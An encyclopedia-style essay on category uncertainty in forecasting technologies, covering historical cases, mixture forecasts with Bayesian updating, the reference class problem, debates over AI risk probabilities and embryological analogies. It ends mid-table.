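# Category uncertainty in forecasting and governing transformative technologies

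## What it means not to know what kind of technology is developing

Category uncertainty means not knowing what kind of technology a new technology will turn out to be. It arises early, when engineers have something that works but nobody yet knows what people will mostly use it for, what it will replace, or which older technology its effects will resemble. It matters to forecasters because they usually predict the course of a new technology from those of earlier ones, and to governments because many laws apply to specific categories, such as medicines, weapons or crops. The main current case is artificial intelligence (AI). People who agree on what today's systems can do still disagree on whether to compare them to electricity, the printing press or no earlier technology at all.

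In *Why All the ChatGPT Predictions Are Bogus* (The Atlantic, March 2023), Derek Thompson thought that describing the AI model GPT-4 as "a program that predicts text" was accurate but too narrow to forecast from. He compared this with how people might have described two older inventions. Someone who saw an English steam engine in 1780 might have correctly called it a device for pumping water out of coal mines, without foreseeing an economy that could grow faster than its population, which Thompson thinks steam power made possible. Someone who saw Thomas Edison's light bulb in 1879 might have called it a replacement for whale oil in lamps and missed the electric heating and machines that came after it.

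According to Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), inventors built the steam engine to drain flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Improvements then made it a source of power for textile factories and iron mills, then for railways and steamships, and eventually for generating electricity.

The light bulb is a weaker example because Edison was right about what kind of technology he was making before he had the lamp. He wanted to replace gas, and in a September 1878 interview for the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel*, he promised that the wire that carried the light would also bring enough power and heat to run an elevator or a sewing machine and to cook dinner. He was too hopeful about the timing, since he expected to show the public his light within a few weeks and Thompson's scene in the laboratory takes place the following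 year.

### Timing, size and kind

Edison's mistake shows that a person can answer one question about a technology well and another badly. Forecasters ask when something will happen, how large it will be and what kind of thing it is, and Rosenberg's history has a good example of each.

Electricity in factories is a case of uncertain timing. Dynamos, which generate electric current, came into use in the early 1880s, but electrification brought no significant measured gain in factory productivity until the 1920s. In 1910, 25 percent of American factories used electric power; twenty years later, 75 percent did. Owners had to redesign their buildings and rearrange their machines to get the benefit, and those whose steam-driven plants still worked preferred to wait until they wore out. An observer in 1885 could have known that electricity would drive machinery and still have been wrong by decades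 about when it would raise productivity.

Before 1950, the prevailing but mistaken view was that a few computers could probably satisfy the whole world's demand. Rosenberg is fairly kind to Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, who rejected the idea of a large market. The market really was small for a machine like the ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long.

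Radio is a clear example of someone mistaking what kind of technology was developing. Guglielmo Marconi, its inventor, saw it as a way to send private messages between two points that no wire could join, and he expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies. David Sarnoff, who later led the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), imagined using the same physical effect to bring news and music to every household.

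Suppose an analyst in Marconi's day had tried to estimate the size of the radio market. The sensible method would have been to count ships, newspaper offices and naval stations. Even with faultless arithmetic, the answer would have been far too small, because the analyst had decided what radio was before starting to count. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, made a similar assumption about computers. As late as 1956, he said that if the logic of a machine for differential equations turned out to suit department-store billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Anyone who shared that belief would have forecast demand for computers from the number of places with differential equations to solve.

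Predictions of timing depend on classification in the same way, including one in Rosenberg's essay. Economists in the 1990s were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Rosenberg replied that the computer was a general purpose technology even more complex than electricity, which had needed about forty years to dominate manufacturing. Since only twenty-five years had passed since the microprocessor, he argued, the great benefits might still lie ahead. This forecast depends almost entirely on the comparison with electricity. If he had classed the computer as office equipment, twenty-five years would have looked like ample time for the benefits to appear, and their absence would have looked like evidence that computers did little for productivity.

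Some terms make this reasoning easier to describe:

- A technology's *category* is the kind that people take it to belong to, such as a consumer product or a weapon, when they infer its future from that kind.
- Its *trajectory* is the course over time of its capability, cost, adoption or effects.
- A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes base rates, meaning how often or how fast something happened in those cases.
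- A forecaster who works from such a record takes the *outside view*; one who reasons from the details of the case at hand takes the *inside view*.
- A *general-purpose technology* is one, like electricity, that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions.

In these terms, Rosenberg took an outside view of the computer's trajectory, with a reference class that consisted of electricity alone, and he chose that class because he had put the computer in the category of general-purpose technologies. Category uncertainty is doubt about that last step. It differs from doubt about how fast a technology will develop once its category is known, which is the doubt that a margin of error around a forecast usually expresses. (Statisticians know a wider form of the trouble as the reference class problem: any case belongs to many classes at once, and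 their base rates differ.)

Knowing what kind of technology is developing narrows the range of plausible forecasts and helps forecasters decide what to measure, but it does not determine how large the effects will be. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) treats the kind of a technology and the size of its effects as separate questions. Its example is Wikipedia, a new cultural technology that may have only limited effects, whereas print helped to bring about the Enlightenment.

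### Hidden kinds and undecided kinds

There are two ways of not knowing what kind of thing a technology is. In the first, the kind is already fixed but nobody has discovered it yet. Aspirin, for example, was used for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks by thinning the blood. It had thinned blood all along, and better trials would have revealed its value to heart patients sooner. Thompson's comparison of AI to a ten-day embryo of unknown species fits this case, at least on its face, because an embryo's species does not depend on anyone's choices.

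In other cases, the kind of technology is not yet settled, because users, firms and laws will help decide it. Marconi's apparatus became a broadcasting device when companies put out programmes and households bought receivers, so examining it before then could not have shown that it was one.

The video cassette recorder is a similar case. American developers first conceived of it as equipment for television stations, and the pioneers, RCA and Ampex, gave up before they had a truly usable product. Some Americans saw that households might want one, but in Rosenberg's account, the Japanese firms Matsushita and Sony were distinguished by their confidence that they could lower the cost and raise the performance, and they made thousands of small improvements to do so. If they had given up too, the recorder might have stayed in the studio, and a forecaster who classed it as studio equipment would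 have been right.

The economic theorist David Lane and his co-author Robert Maxfield use the term "ontological uncertainty" for the doubt people face when they don't yet know what kind of technology is developing. *Ontological uncertainty and innovation* (Lane and Maxfield, 2005) distinguishes it from two other sorts of uncertainty. In the working-paper version, they define truth uncertainty as doubt about whether a proposition is true, and semantic uncertainty as doubt about what it means. Ontological uncertainty is doubt about what kinds of entities inhabit the world in which a person has to act. They complain that most of the economic literature deals only with truth uncertainty.

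Lane explains why the difference matters for decisions in a later chapter, in *Complexity and Innovation Dynamics*. A person who is uncertain only about a fact can list every possible consequence of each action but does not know which will occur. Under ontological uncertainty, nobody can make that list, because the decision-maker does not know which other people and organisations will carry the effects of the action onward, or by what criteria they will judge those effects. Lane describes these agents and criteria as "under construction", and the decision-maker's own action helps to shape them.

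Lane uses printing as an example. Johannes Gutenberg's workshop solved the well-defined problem of copying manuscripts faster and more cheaply than a scribe could. A rival could have estimated the odds that the press would be cheaper, because that was a question of fact. But Johann Fust and Peter Schoeffer, who ran the first printing enterprise, had to pay for the paper for more than a hundred copies of a text before they sold any. They then needed buyers who had never been able to afford a manuscript, and they had to work out what these people would want to read and how to present it. Their answers, and those of other early printers, produced new kinds of texts and new uses for reading. Before that happened, a forecaster could have estimated the demand for cheap manuscripts, but not the demand for a kind of book that did not exist among readers who did not yet buy books. There was also semantic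 uncertainty, because printers were changing what counted as a book and therefore the meaning of a statement like "there is a large market for books."

Lane and his colleagues gave up the aim of predicting quantities and decided that a theory of innovation should help people tell causally convincing histories of it. Rosenberg comes close to this position when he suggests that "ignorance" describes the early outlook for the laser or the computer better than "uncertainty," because decision-makers had no informative probabilities to work with.

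Both men probably claim more than their evidence supports. Sarnoff thought of broadcasting, and Edison thought of electric stoves and elevators, so an incomplete list of possibilities can still include some correct ones. But Sarnoff's prediction is famous because it came true, and his contemporaries had no sure way to tell it from the predictions that would fail. It seems that a forecaster can name some candidate categories for an undecided technology and think some likelier than others, but cannot claim to have named them all.

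The two forms of uncertainty also call for different responses from governments. If a technology already belongs to a kind that has not been identified, research is the remedy, and a government can wait for the results without changing them. But if the kind is still undecided, the government's own actions will help decide it. For example, a law that allows only licensed professionals to own a device helps make it professional equipment.

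Many technologies involve both forms at once. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser because, they said, light waves had never been of any importance to communications. They were wrong about a hidden fact, since light was physically able to carry signals. But whether the laser would be useful to a telephone company was still undecided, because that depended on optical fibre good enough for telephone traffic, which other people had yet to develop. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

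### The categories proposed for AI

Four categories come up most often in arguments about AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classify AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet, a view they call "AI as normal technology". Thompson (2026) contrasts this view with its main rival in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Farrell and colleagues class large AI models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, that lets people use and reorganise information others have accumulated. A third group expects a self-improving agent that builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn, a cycle called recursive self-improvement. Others regard AI chiefly as a strategic weapon, whether for hacking an enemy's digital infrastructure or for giving lasting power to the country that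 gets ahead.

These categories can overlap. A general-purpose technology may have military uses, and Thompson links the prospect of lasting national advantage directly to self-improvement. The categories also involve different kinds of uncertainty. Whether AI systems can keep improving their successors without running into some obstacle is largely an engineering fact that nobody yet knows, while how they will alter the spread of information depends more on choices not yet made. Farrell and colleagues point out that print acquired editors, peer review and libel law only because people worked to create them. Thompson believes that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are disagreements about how normal a technology AI is, so two people may recommend opposite laws even if they agree on all the present facts.

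### Evidence that bears on the problem

Historical cases are the most familiar evidence, but they are a biased sample. Rosenberg calls his discussion "anecdotal" and says that he deliberately chose important innovations. A collection like his will include technologies that contemporaries underrated and that then grew enormous, but probably not those that inspired grand hopes and stayed small. He does mention one exception, the Concorde, which succeeded technically but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Such cases show that capable people misjudge what kind of technology they are looking at, but not how often this happens or whether underestimates are more common than overestimates.

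Studying how category uncertainty affects forecasting requires forecasts that people wrote down in advance and somebody later checked, including forecasts for technologies that came to little. Probability theory supplies rules for combining the predictions that follow from several possible categories, and psychologists have tested whether people follow such rules when they cannot tell what category a thing belongs to. Findings from biology can help test whether a growing organism is a sound model for a developing technology. For AI, there are surveys of what specialists expect, and models that start from different classifications and whose predictions can be compared. Court and legislative records are also relevant, because courts and legislatures have often had to put a new technology into a legal category while its eventual uses were still in doubt.

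## How to compute a forecast when the category is uncertain

A forecaster who has several candidate categories for a technology does not have to choose one of them. She can predict what would happen under each category and then average the predictions, giving more weight to the likelier categories. This is a *mixture forecast*, and it follows from a basic rule of probability:

P(outcome) = Σ P(category) × P(outcome | category)

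Here Σ means "add up over all categories" and the vertical bar means "given". For each category, the forecaster needs a weight and a prediction that assumes the category is correct. The categories must not overlap, and their weights must add up to 100 percent. Experiments suggest that people often skip the averaging and predict from the most likely category alone.

### An example with invented numbers

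Suppose a government wants to know how much a new technology will add to annual economic growth. If it turns out to be a consumer product, it will add 0.5 percentage points. If it is a general-purpose technology, it will add 3 points, and if it is a self-improving technology, it will add 20. The forecaster gives these categories weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Her mean forecast is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.2 points

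This happens to be close to the figure for a general-purpose technology, but she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the technology is something else. If ministers prepared for growth of about 3 points, they would be preparing for a case that she thinks will probably not happen.

The mean therefore needs a measure of spread beside it. The variance of a mixture, which is the average squared distance from the mean, splits into two parts:

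Total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

In this formula, wᵢ is the weight of category i, mᵢ is the prediction under that category, σᵢ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and m is the overall mean. The left-hand sum is the variance within categories, which comes from not knowing how a technology in a given category will develop. The right-hand sum is the variance between categories, which comes from not knowing which category the technology belongs to. In the example, the variance between categories is about 32.6, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The self-improving category accounts for 87 percent of that variance, although its weight is only 10 percent.

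Now suppose the predictions for the three categories have standard deviations of 0.3, 1 and 8 points. The variance within categories is then about 6.8. Better research on how consumer products or general-purpose technologies spread could reduce that variance, but it would not reduce the variance between categories, which is 32.6.

The mean is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If the forecaster moves 5 percentage points of weight from the consumer product to the self-improving technology, her mean rises from 3.2 to about 4.2 points. Few people could explain why they chose a weight of 15 percent rather than 10, so she should not treat the mean as accurate to the nearest point.

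Some forecasters would rather not report a mean. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on AI forecasts, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not below 3 percent. A mean may not describe a typical case, but a median leaves out how large the results above it could be, which matters to anyone deciding how much to prepare. In the growth example, the median is below 1 point, and it would be the same if the self-improving technology added 200 points instead of 20.

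### Changing the weights as evidence arrives

When the forecaster gets new evidence, she can revise her weights with Bayes' rule. She multiplies each category's weight by the probability of seeing that evidence if the category were correct (the likelihood). Then she rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a new technology is a consumer product, 30 percent that it is a general-purpose technology and 10 percent that it is a self-improving one. She then learns that sales doubled in its first year. She thinks this had a 90 percent chance of happening with a consumer product, 80 percent with a general-purpose technology and 70 percent with a self-improving one. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching chance gives 0.54, 0.24 and 0.07, which add up to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 gives new weights of about 64, 28 and 8 percent.

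Now suppose she had learned instead that the technology was doing much of the work of designing its own successor. If she gives this news likelihoods of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, her weights change a great deal:

| Category | Added growth | Original weight | After the sales figures | After the design news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | 0.5 points | 60% | 64% | 25% |
| General-purpose technology | 3 points | 30% | 28% | 37.5% |
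| Self-improving technology | 20 points | 10% | 8% | 37.5% |
| Mean forecast | | 3.2 points | 2.8 points | 8.75 points |

The design news is *discriminating evidence*, meaning that it is much more likely under one category than under another. The sales figures slightly lower the weight of the most dramatic category here, even though an enthusiast might cite them as a sign that the technology will transform the economy. The forecaster should also avoid counting evidence twice, so if five newspapers report the same sales figures, she should multiply by the likelihoods only once.

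### The reference class problem

The arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster still has to find the numbers. If she takes them from past cases, she runs into the reference class problem, because a technology belongs to several classes with different base rates. The logician John Venn discussed this problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) limits the problem to conflicts between classes where neither contains the other.

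*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. She has to show that the spill doubled her risk, so she needs a figure for her risk without it. Her lawyer will suggest the rate among women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant will point out that she smokes and suggest a class with a higher rate. If the jury tries to be fair by using everything it knows about her, the class will contain only her, and the jury will have no statistics from which to estimate her risk.

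Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also arises under the other interpretations of probability, so a forecaster does not avoid it by treating her probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on Hájek to explain that she must still decide which objective facts ought to constrain her degree of belief, and that the rates in different classes are among those facts.

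Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, improves on this by narrowing the class only by features that correlate with the outcome. To forecast the price of a house, for example, the class should be narrowed by the number of bathrooms, which helps to predict price, but not by the street number, which probably doesn't. The best class contains the cases that share all the relevant features with the one being forecast, as long as there are enough of them. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

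Narrowing the reference class to cases that share the relevant features works well for houses, because thousands of them are sold, but there are few comparable technologies. A forecaster who thinks AI is a general-purpose technology can look at steam, electricity, the computer, the internet and not many others. If she narrows the class to technologies that process information, she may have two left. She also has no good way to find out which features are relevant, because in a sample of five, many features will correlate with the outcome by chance.

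Cheng's own remedy comes from statistical methods for choosing between models. A very wiggly curve fitted to a set of points will follow the random noise in the data and predict new points badly, while a straight line may miss a real bend. Cheng argues that a very narrow reference class has the same problem as the wiggly curve, and a very broad one the same problem as the line. Statisticians balance the two with formulas such as the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra quantity it has to estimate. A court could use such a formula to decide which side's reference class is better.

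Cheng says this solves the problem only for courts. Nobody knows how to find the best model of a phenomenon, but a court only has to compare the classes that the two parties propose. Franklin thinks the method is workable but points out that statisticians have other respectable methods that judge a curve by its smoothness rather than by how many quantities it contains. *The Material Theory of Induction* goes further and denies that any universal principle favours simpler theories. It treats a preference for simplicity as a stand-in for facts that people already know about the subject.

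A technology forecaster could use Cheng's method to test whether the past spread of technologies is easier to predict when she treats general-purpose technologies as a separate class. If it is, she has learned something about P(outcome | category). But she still has no figure for P(category), because the test doesn't show whether the new technology belongs to that class.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes easier to solve when somebody makes many predictions. For example, two models that predict which patients will return to hospital may both match the records for every group that anyone has checked, yet give different predictions for thousands of individuals. The hospital can use the patients for whom one model predicts a much higher risk than the other as a new reference class, count how many return, and correct whichever model is wrong. Repeating this can remove most of the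 disagreement. But as Roth and Tolbert say, the method does not work for a single case, and a question like "what kind of technology is AI?" has only one case. It might still help with smaller questions that come up often, such as how quickly firms in each industry will adopt a new AI product.

### When averaging is legitimate

When no class is clearly the best, averaging the rates from all of them can go wrong, as Franklin shows with an old example. Suppose that Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, that 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and that nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin says that this problem is unsolved, and that when the estimates conflict this badly, any combination of them is unreliable.

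Mixture forecasts differ from the Jones example because their weights express doubt about which category applies. In the growth example, the technology is a consumer product, a general-purpose technology, or a self-improving one, and the forecaster doesn't know which. Jones certainly belongs to both classes, so an average of 50 percent would not express uncertainty about anything. It could also be far from the true rate, since Texan philosophers might nearly all be rich or nearly all be poor.

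The categories people propose for AI often overlap, as Jones's do, so a forecaster who gave "general-purpose technology", "cultural technology" and "weapon" weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent would be making a mistake. She has to redefine the categories so that only one can apply, for example "a general-purpose technology that does not improve itself" and "a general-purpose technology that does". This makes the formula valid, but it may leave her with categories that have no past members, and then she has to predict from theory or judgement.

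All of these remedies require judgement, but the calculation can still be useful. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) accepts that reference class problems are everywhere but still defends formal analysis in court, where a witness can use judgement to select a class and a judge can use the analysis to evaluate an inference. A forecaster can similarly publish her classes and weights so that other people can replace them and see how much the answer changes.

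### Keeping some probability for categories nobody has listed

The weights in the growth example add up to 100 percent, so the forecaster has given no probability to any category she did not think of. She can correct this with a *catch-all*, a share of probability for "none of the categories listed". The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested the idea in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind, and he advised against giving the catch-all a number.

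Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, argue that people can weigh an ordinary hypothesis against others because they can use the theory behind it to work out what evidence to expect. The catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, has no theory behind it. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore add a term to Bayes' formula that is the product of two unknowns, the weight of the catch-all and the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true.

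Those unknowns can make a large difference. Suppose the growth forecaster ignores Shimony's advice and reserves 10 percent for the catch-all. The other weights shrink to 54, 27 and 9 percent and together contribute 2.88 points. Her mean is 2.88 points plus a tenth of whatever an unlisted kind of technology would add to growth. If such a technology could add anywhere from −10 to 30 points, her mean could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.9.

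She can avoid this by forecasting a mean of 3.2 points on the condition that the technology is one of the three kinds she listed. The statistician Dennis Lindley defended this approach in a discussion that Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. He held that probabilities apply only among the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if somebody suggests a brilliant new one tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Another statistician, Maurice Bartlett, objected that Lindley would then be inconsistent.

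Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to add a new hypothesis. It moves probability between hypotheses that already have some. An unlisted hypothesis has zero probability and stays there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating alone is not enough to acquire new hypotheses, although a larger reasoning system that includes updating might construct them.

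Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the difficulty with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1 percent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen is careful and 20 percent if it is careless. All five test positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion in a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 in a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she suspects that her test strips are contaminated and would show a positive result for anything.

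Her suspicion is reasonable, but she could not have reached it by updating the weights of the explanations she already had. Once she has thought of it, she has to choose a starting weight, though the choice doesn't matter much here. Even if she gives contaminated strips only one chance in a thousand, the five positive tests raise that probability to about 86 percent, because the other explanations fit the results so badly. A new category of technology will rarely fit the evidence so much better than the old ones, so its starting weight will matter more.

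The usual proposal for adding a new hypothesis is to keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call this rule "reverse Bayesianism", and Wenmackers and Romeijn adopt a version of it. If the growth forecaster thinks of a fourth category and gives it 20 percent, her original weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent fall to 48, 24 and 8 percent. She needs a separate reason for giving the new category 20 percent, because the rule doesn't provide one.

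Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that a new possibility sometimes ought to change even the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody points out that they might be planning his surprise party, which he had not thought of. This makes friendship more likely relative to an affair, although he had already considered both.

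A new category can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a forecaster in 1905 thinks radio will probably be equipment for ships and is less likely to be a telephone for private homes. Then she hears the idea of broadcasting. If factories may one day make cheap receivers for millions of households, a radio telephone for the home also becomes more plausible, and she should raise its probability relative to ship equipment. Keeping the old ratios is a sensible default when a new category has no bearing on how the old ones compare, but a forecaster has to check whether that is so.

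History might give a rough idea of how much weight the catch-all category should get. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models people who draw objects one after another and have beliefs about whether the next will be of a kind they have never seen. Similarly, a forecaster could count how often past technologies ended up outside every category that contemporaries had proposed. If this happened in two cases out of ten, 20 percent would be a reasonable starting weight, though she still wouldn't know what growth to predict under the catch-all.

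### Whether probabilities for AI risk have a foundation

Narayanan and Kapoor, who class AI as a normal technology, think these difficulties are insurmountable for the most serious risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could try to justify such an estimate to a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a reliable theory, or her own judgement, but they argue that none of these is adequate for this risk.

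Past cases work well for car insurance, where choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by about 20 percent. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps in judging whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

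Forecasters must then rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more.

A good track record would not show which forecaster is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

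They do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful. They also describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, so their objection applies more strongly to some parts of a mixture forecast than to others. There are a few precedents for the growth that follows from a general-purpose technology, but none for the growth that follows from a self-improving one. The weights on the categories rest almost entirely on argument. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise answer, because in the growth example the category without precedents produces most of the variance and well over half of the mean.

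Defenders of such probabilities reply that a government has to decide anyway, and that its decision implies weights whether or not it states any. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a restriction on AI would cost 1 billion dollars and would prevent a loss of 50 billion if AI turned out to be dangerous. The restriction is worth its cost if the probability of danger is above 1/50, or 2 percent. A government that considers these figures and declines to impose the restriction is acting as if the probability were lower. A researcher on MTAIR, a project that models AI risk, takes a similar approach in an email that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in his newsletter. The researcher argues that the probability of doom matters only for particular decisions, so the first step is to find the threshold at which a decision would change.

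This reply shows that refusing to give a number does not make a policy neutral. But the decision shows only whether the government's implied probability is above or below 2 percent, and only if the government is trying to minimise expected losses. A government that prepares for the worst case, or that refuses to restrict people's freedom without public proof, need not have any such probability in mind. Even when a decision does imply a probability, that probability may lack good grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the arithmetic and still say that a government owes its citizens a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

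Their objection also limits their own claims. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In the discussion of the essay on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable, since uncertainty counts against confident claims on either side. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they have not tried to quantify probabilities and are describing what they see as the median outcome, in which AI spreads over decades as electricity and computers did. That is a forecast from a reference class, and a median gives little information about unlikely but extreme cases. A person could accept it in full and still assign a 10 percent probability to a self-improving technology.

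## Biological and developmental analogies

People often say that technologies mature, evolve or die out, and some base forecasts on this resemblance to living things. Such an analogy serves as a reference class, because it lets a forecaster apply what biologists know about thousands of organisms to a technology with few precedents. The analogy can fail if the biology is wrong, or if the technology differs from an organism in the respect that matters for the forecast.

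### An embryo of unknown species

In his 2023 essay, Thompson asked readers to imagine a picture of a tadpole-like embryo, ten days old and growing exponentially, and to predict its species. It might be a frog, a dog, a woolly mammoth, a human being, or something nobody had ever classified. "You have no way of knowing," he wrote. He thought generative AI, which produces text and images, was similarly larval and might become anything.

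Taken literally, Thompson's puzzle is easier than he makes it sound. A human embryo at ten days is a tiny disc of cells burrowing into the wall of the womb. A dog embryo of that age is a ball of cells that has not yet attached to anything, and a mammoth embryo, if it developed like an elephant's, would have been no further along. Many frogs are tadpoles by then, or nearly. So of his four candidates, only the frog would look like a tadpole on the tenth day. Neither shape nor age alone would identify the embryo, but embryologists have timetables that connect the two. Nobody has a similar timetable for technologies, showing what a general-purpose technology looks like in its third year.

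Thompson's intuition has a respectable history. The nineteenth-century embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer held that embryos show the general features of a large group before the special features of their own species. Charles Darwin quoted him on the subject in *On the Origin of Species* (reproduced by Darwin Online). Von Baer had forgotten to label two small embryos preserved in spirit, and he could not say whether they were lizards, small birds or very young mammals.

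Biologists now doubt that embryos are hardest to identify at the very beginning and become steadily easier, as von Baer's rule would imply if it held throughout development. *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis* (Damatac, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the early studies largely overlooked variation in the first stages. Fertilised eggs divide differently in different species. The embryos then become more alike until around the time the basic body plan appears, and diverge again afterwards, a pattern called the developmental hourglass. Damatac and colleagues compared gene activity in mice between days 3.5 and 13.5 with that in zebrafish during their first two days. The two species were most alike at the neurula stage, when the beginnings of the spinal cord form, and less alike before and after.

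The pattern also depends on which animals are compared. A comparison of ten major animal groups, which Damatac and colleagues discuss, found the opposite, with the greatest differences in the middle of development. Critics objected that it sampled only one species from each group. If both findings hold, a vertebrate in the middle of development is hard to tell from other vertebrates but easy to tell from an insect. The hourglass itself is still disputed, because some later comparisons of anatomy did not find it and most studies have covered few species.

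Many people's belief that embryos look the same comes from unreliable drawings by the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel. In 1868 he published woodcuts of a dog, a chicken and a turtle embryo. Richardson and Keuck (2002), in *Haeckel's ABC of evolution and development*, point out that the three pictures are identical, down to the irregularities in the row of body segments. They are still kinder to Haeckel than many of his critics. They accept the drawings as teaching aids and as evidence for evolution, and note that he acknowledged in writing that embryos can differ between species, even though some of his pictures showed otherwise.

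Richardson, Hanken and colleagues (1997), in *There is no highly conserved embryonic stage in the vertebrates*, went back to real specimens from a wide range of vertebrates. They examined the tailbud stage, at which the embryos were supposed to be virtually identical, and found that the longest were more than ten times the length of the shortest. The embryos also differed in their proportions, in the timing of their organs and in their number of body segments. (An online companion to Oxford University Press' *Development and Evolution* describes the paper as not disputing that a highly conserved stage exists, which is hard to reconcile with its title.)

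Some of these differences predict the adult's form. Vertebrates have from six to several hundred trunk vertebrae, and *Somite number and vertebrate evolution* (Richardson, Allen and colleagues, 1998) reports that the number of segments at the tailbud stage already indicates the adult count. Although the embryo's curled shape and tail would not reveal it, an observer who knew to count the segments could make a fair guess about whether the animal would be long like a snake.

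In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Morphological Identification of Larval Fishes*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2013) sent 100 young fish in turn to five expert laboratories in Taiwan, then checked their identifications against DNA. On average, the laboratories named the right family for 80.1 percent of the fish, the right genus for 41.1 percent and the right species for only 13.5 percent. Even the most accurate laboratory placed two fish of the same species, 2.8 and 3.0 millimetres long, in different families.

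The laboratories also differed in how often they were willing to guess. One named a species for only about eight fish and was right about seven of them. Ko and colleagues recommend that an expert in doubt name only the family. Technology forecasters could do the same. "People will use this in many industries" is a safer claim than "this will spread as electricity did", and it may be enough for some decisions.

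The DNA test did much better than the experts, identifying 69 of the 100 fish to species. Three years earlier, it had identified only 56 from the same samples, because the database of known fish was smaller. The test matches a sample to this database, so for a species missing from it, the test can show little more than the closest family.

Thompson's "no way of knowing" therefore applies to an untrained person looking at a picture of an embryo, but a laboratory with a tissue sample and a good catalogue could identify the species. For some purposes, AI could be tested in a similar way. Experiments can uncover, for example, whether a particular training method will stop producing improvements. But a DNA test can identify an embryo's species because the genome has already determined it. In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female, but no temperature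 will turn it into a frog. Radio in 1900, by contrast, had no equivalent of a genome that made it a broadcasting device.

A technology's kind can still become more settled with time. *Technology emergence as a structuring process* (Marku et al., 2024) describes research in which early technological choices become increasingly hard to reverse. A forecaster who waits may therefore learn more about a technology, as an embryologist would about an embryo, but some of what she learns will result from choices people made while she waited.

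### Why fast early growth says little about final size

Much of the menace of Thompson's embryo comes from its exponential growth, but nearly every embryo, including a mouse's or a whale's, grows exponentially at first. So does anything that follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which growth slows as it nears a ceiling.

Suppose two things both start at a size of 1 and at first double in each period. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. If K is the ceiling, the size after t periods is:

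Size = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2ᵗ)

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
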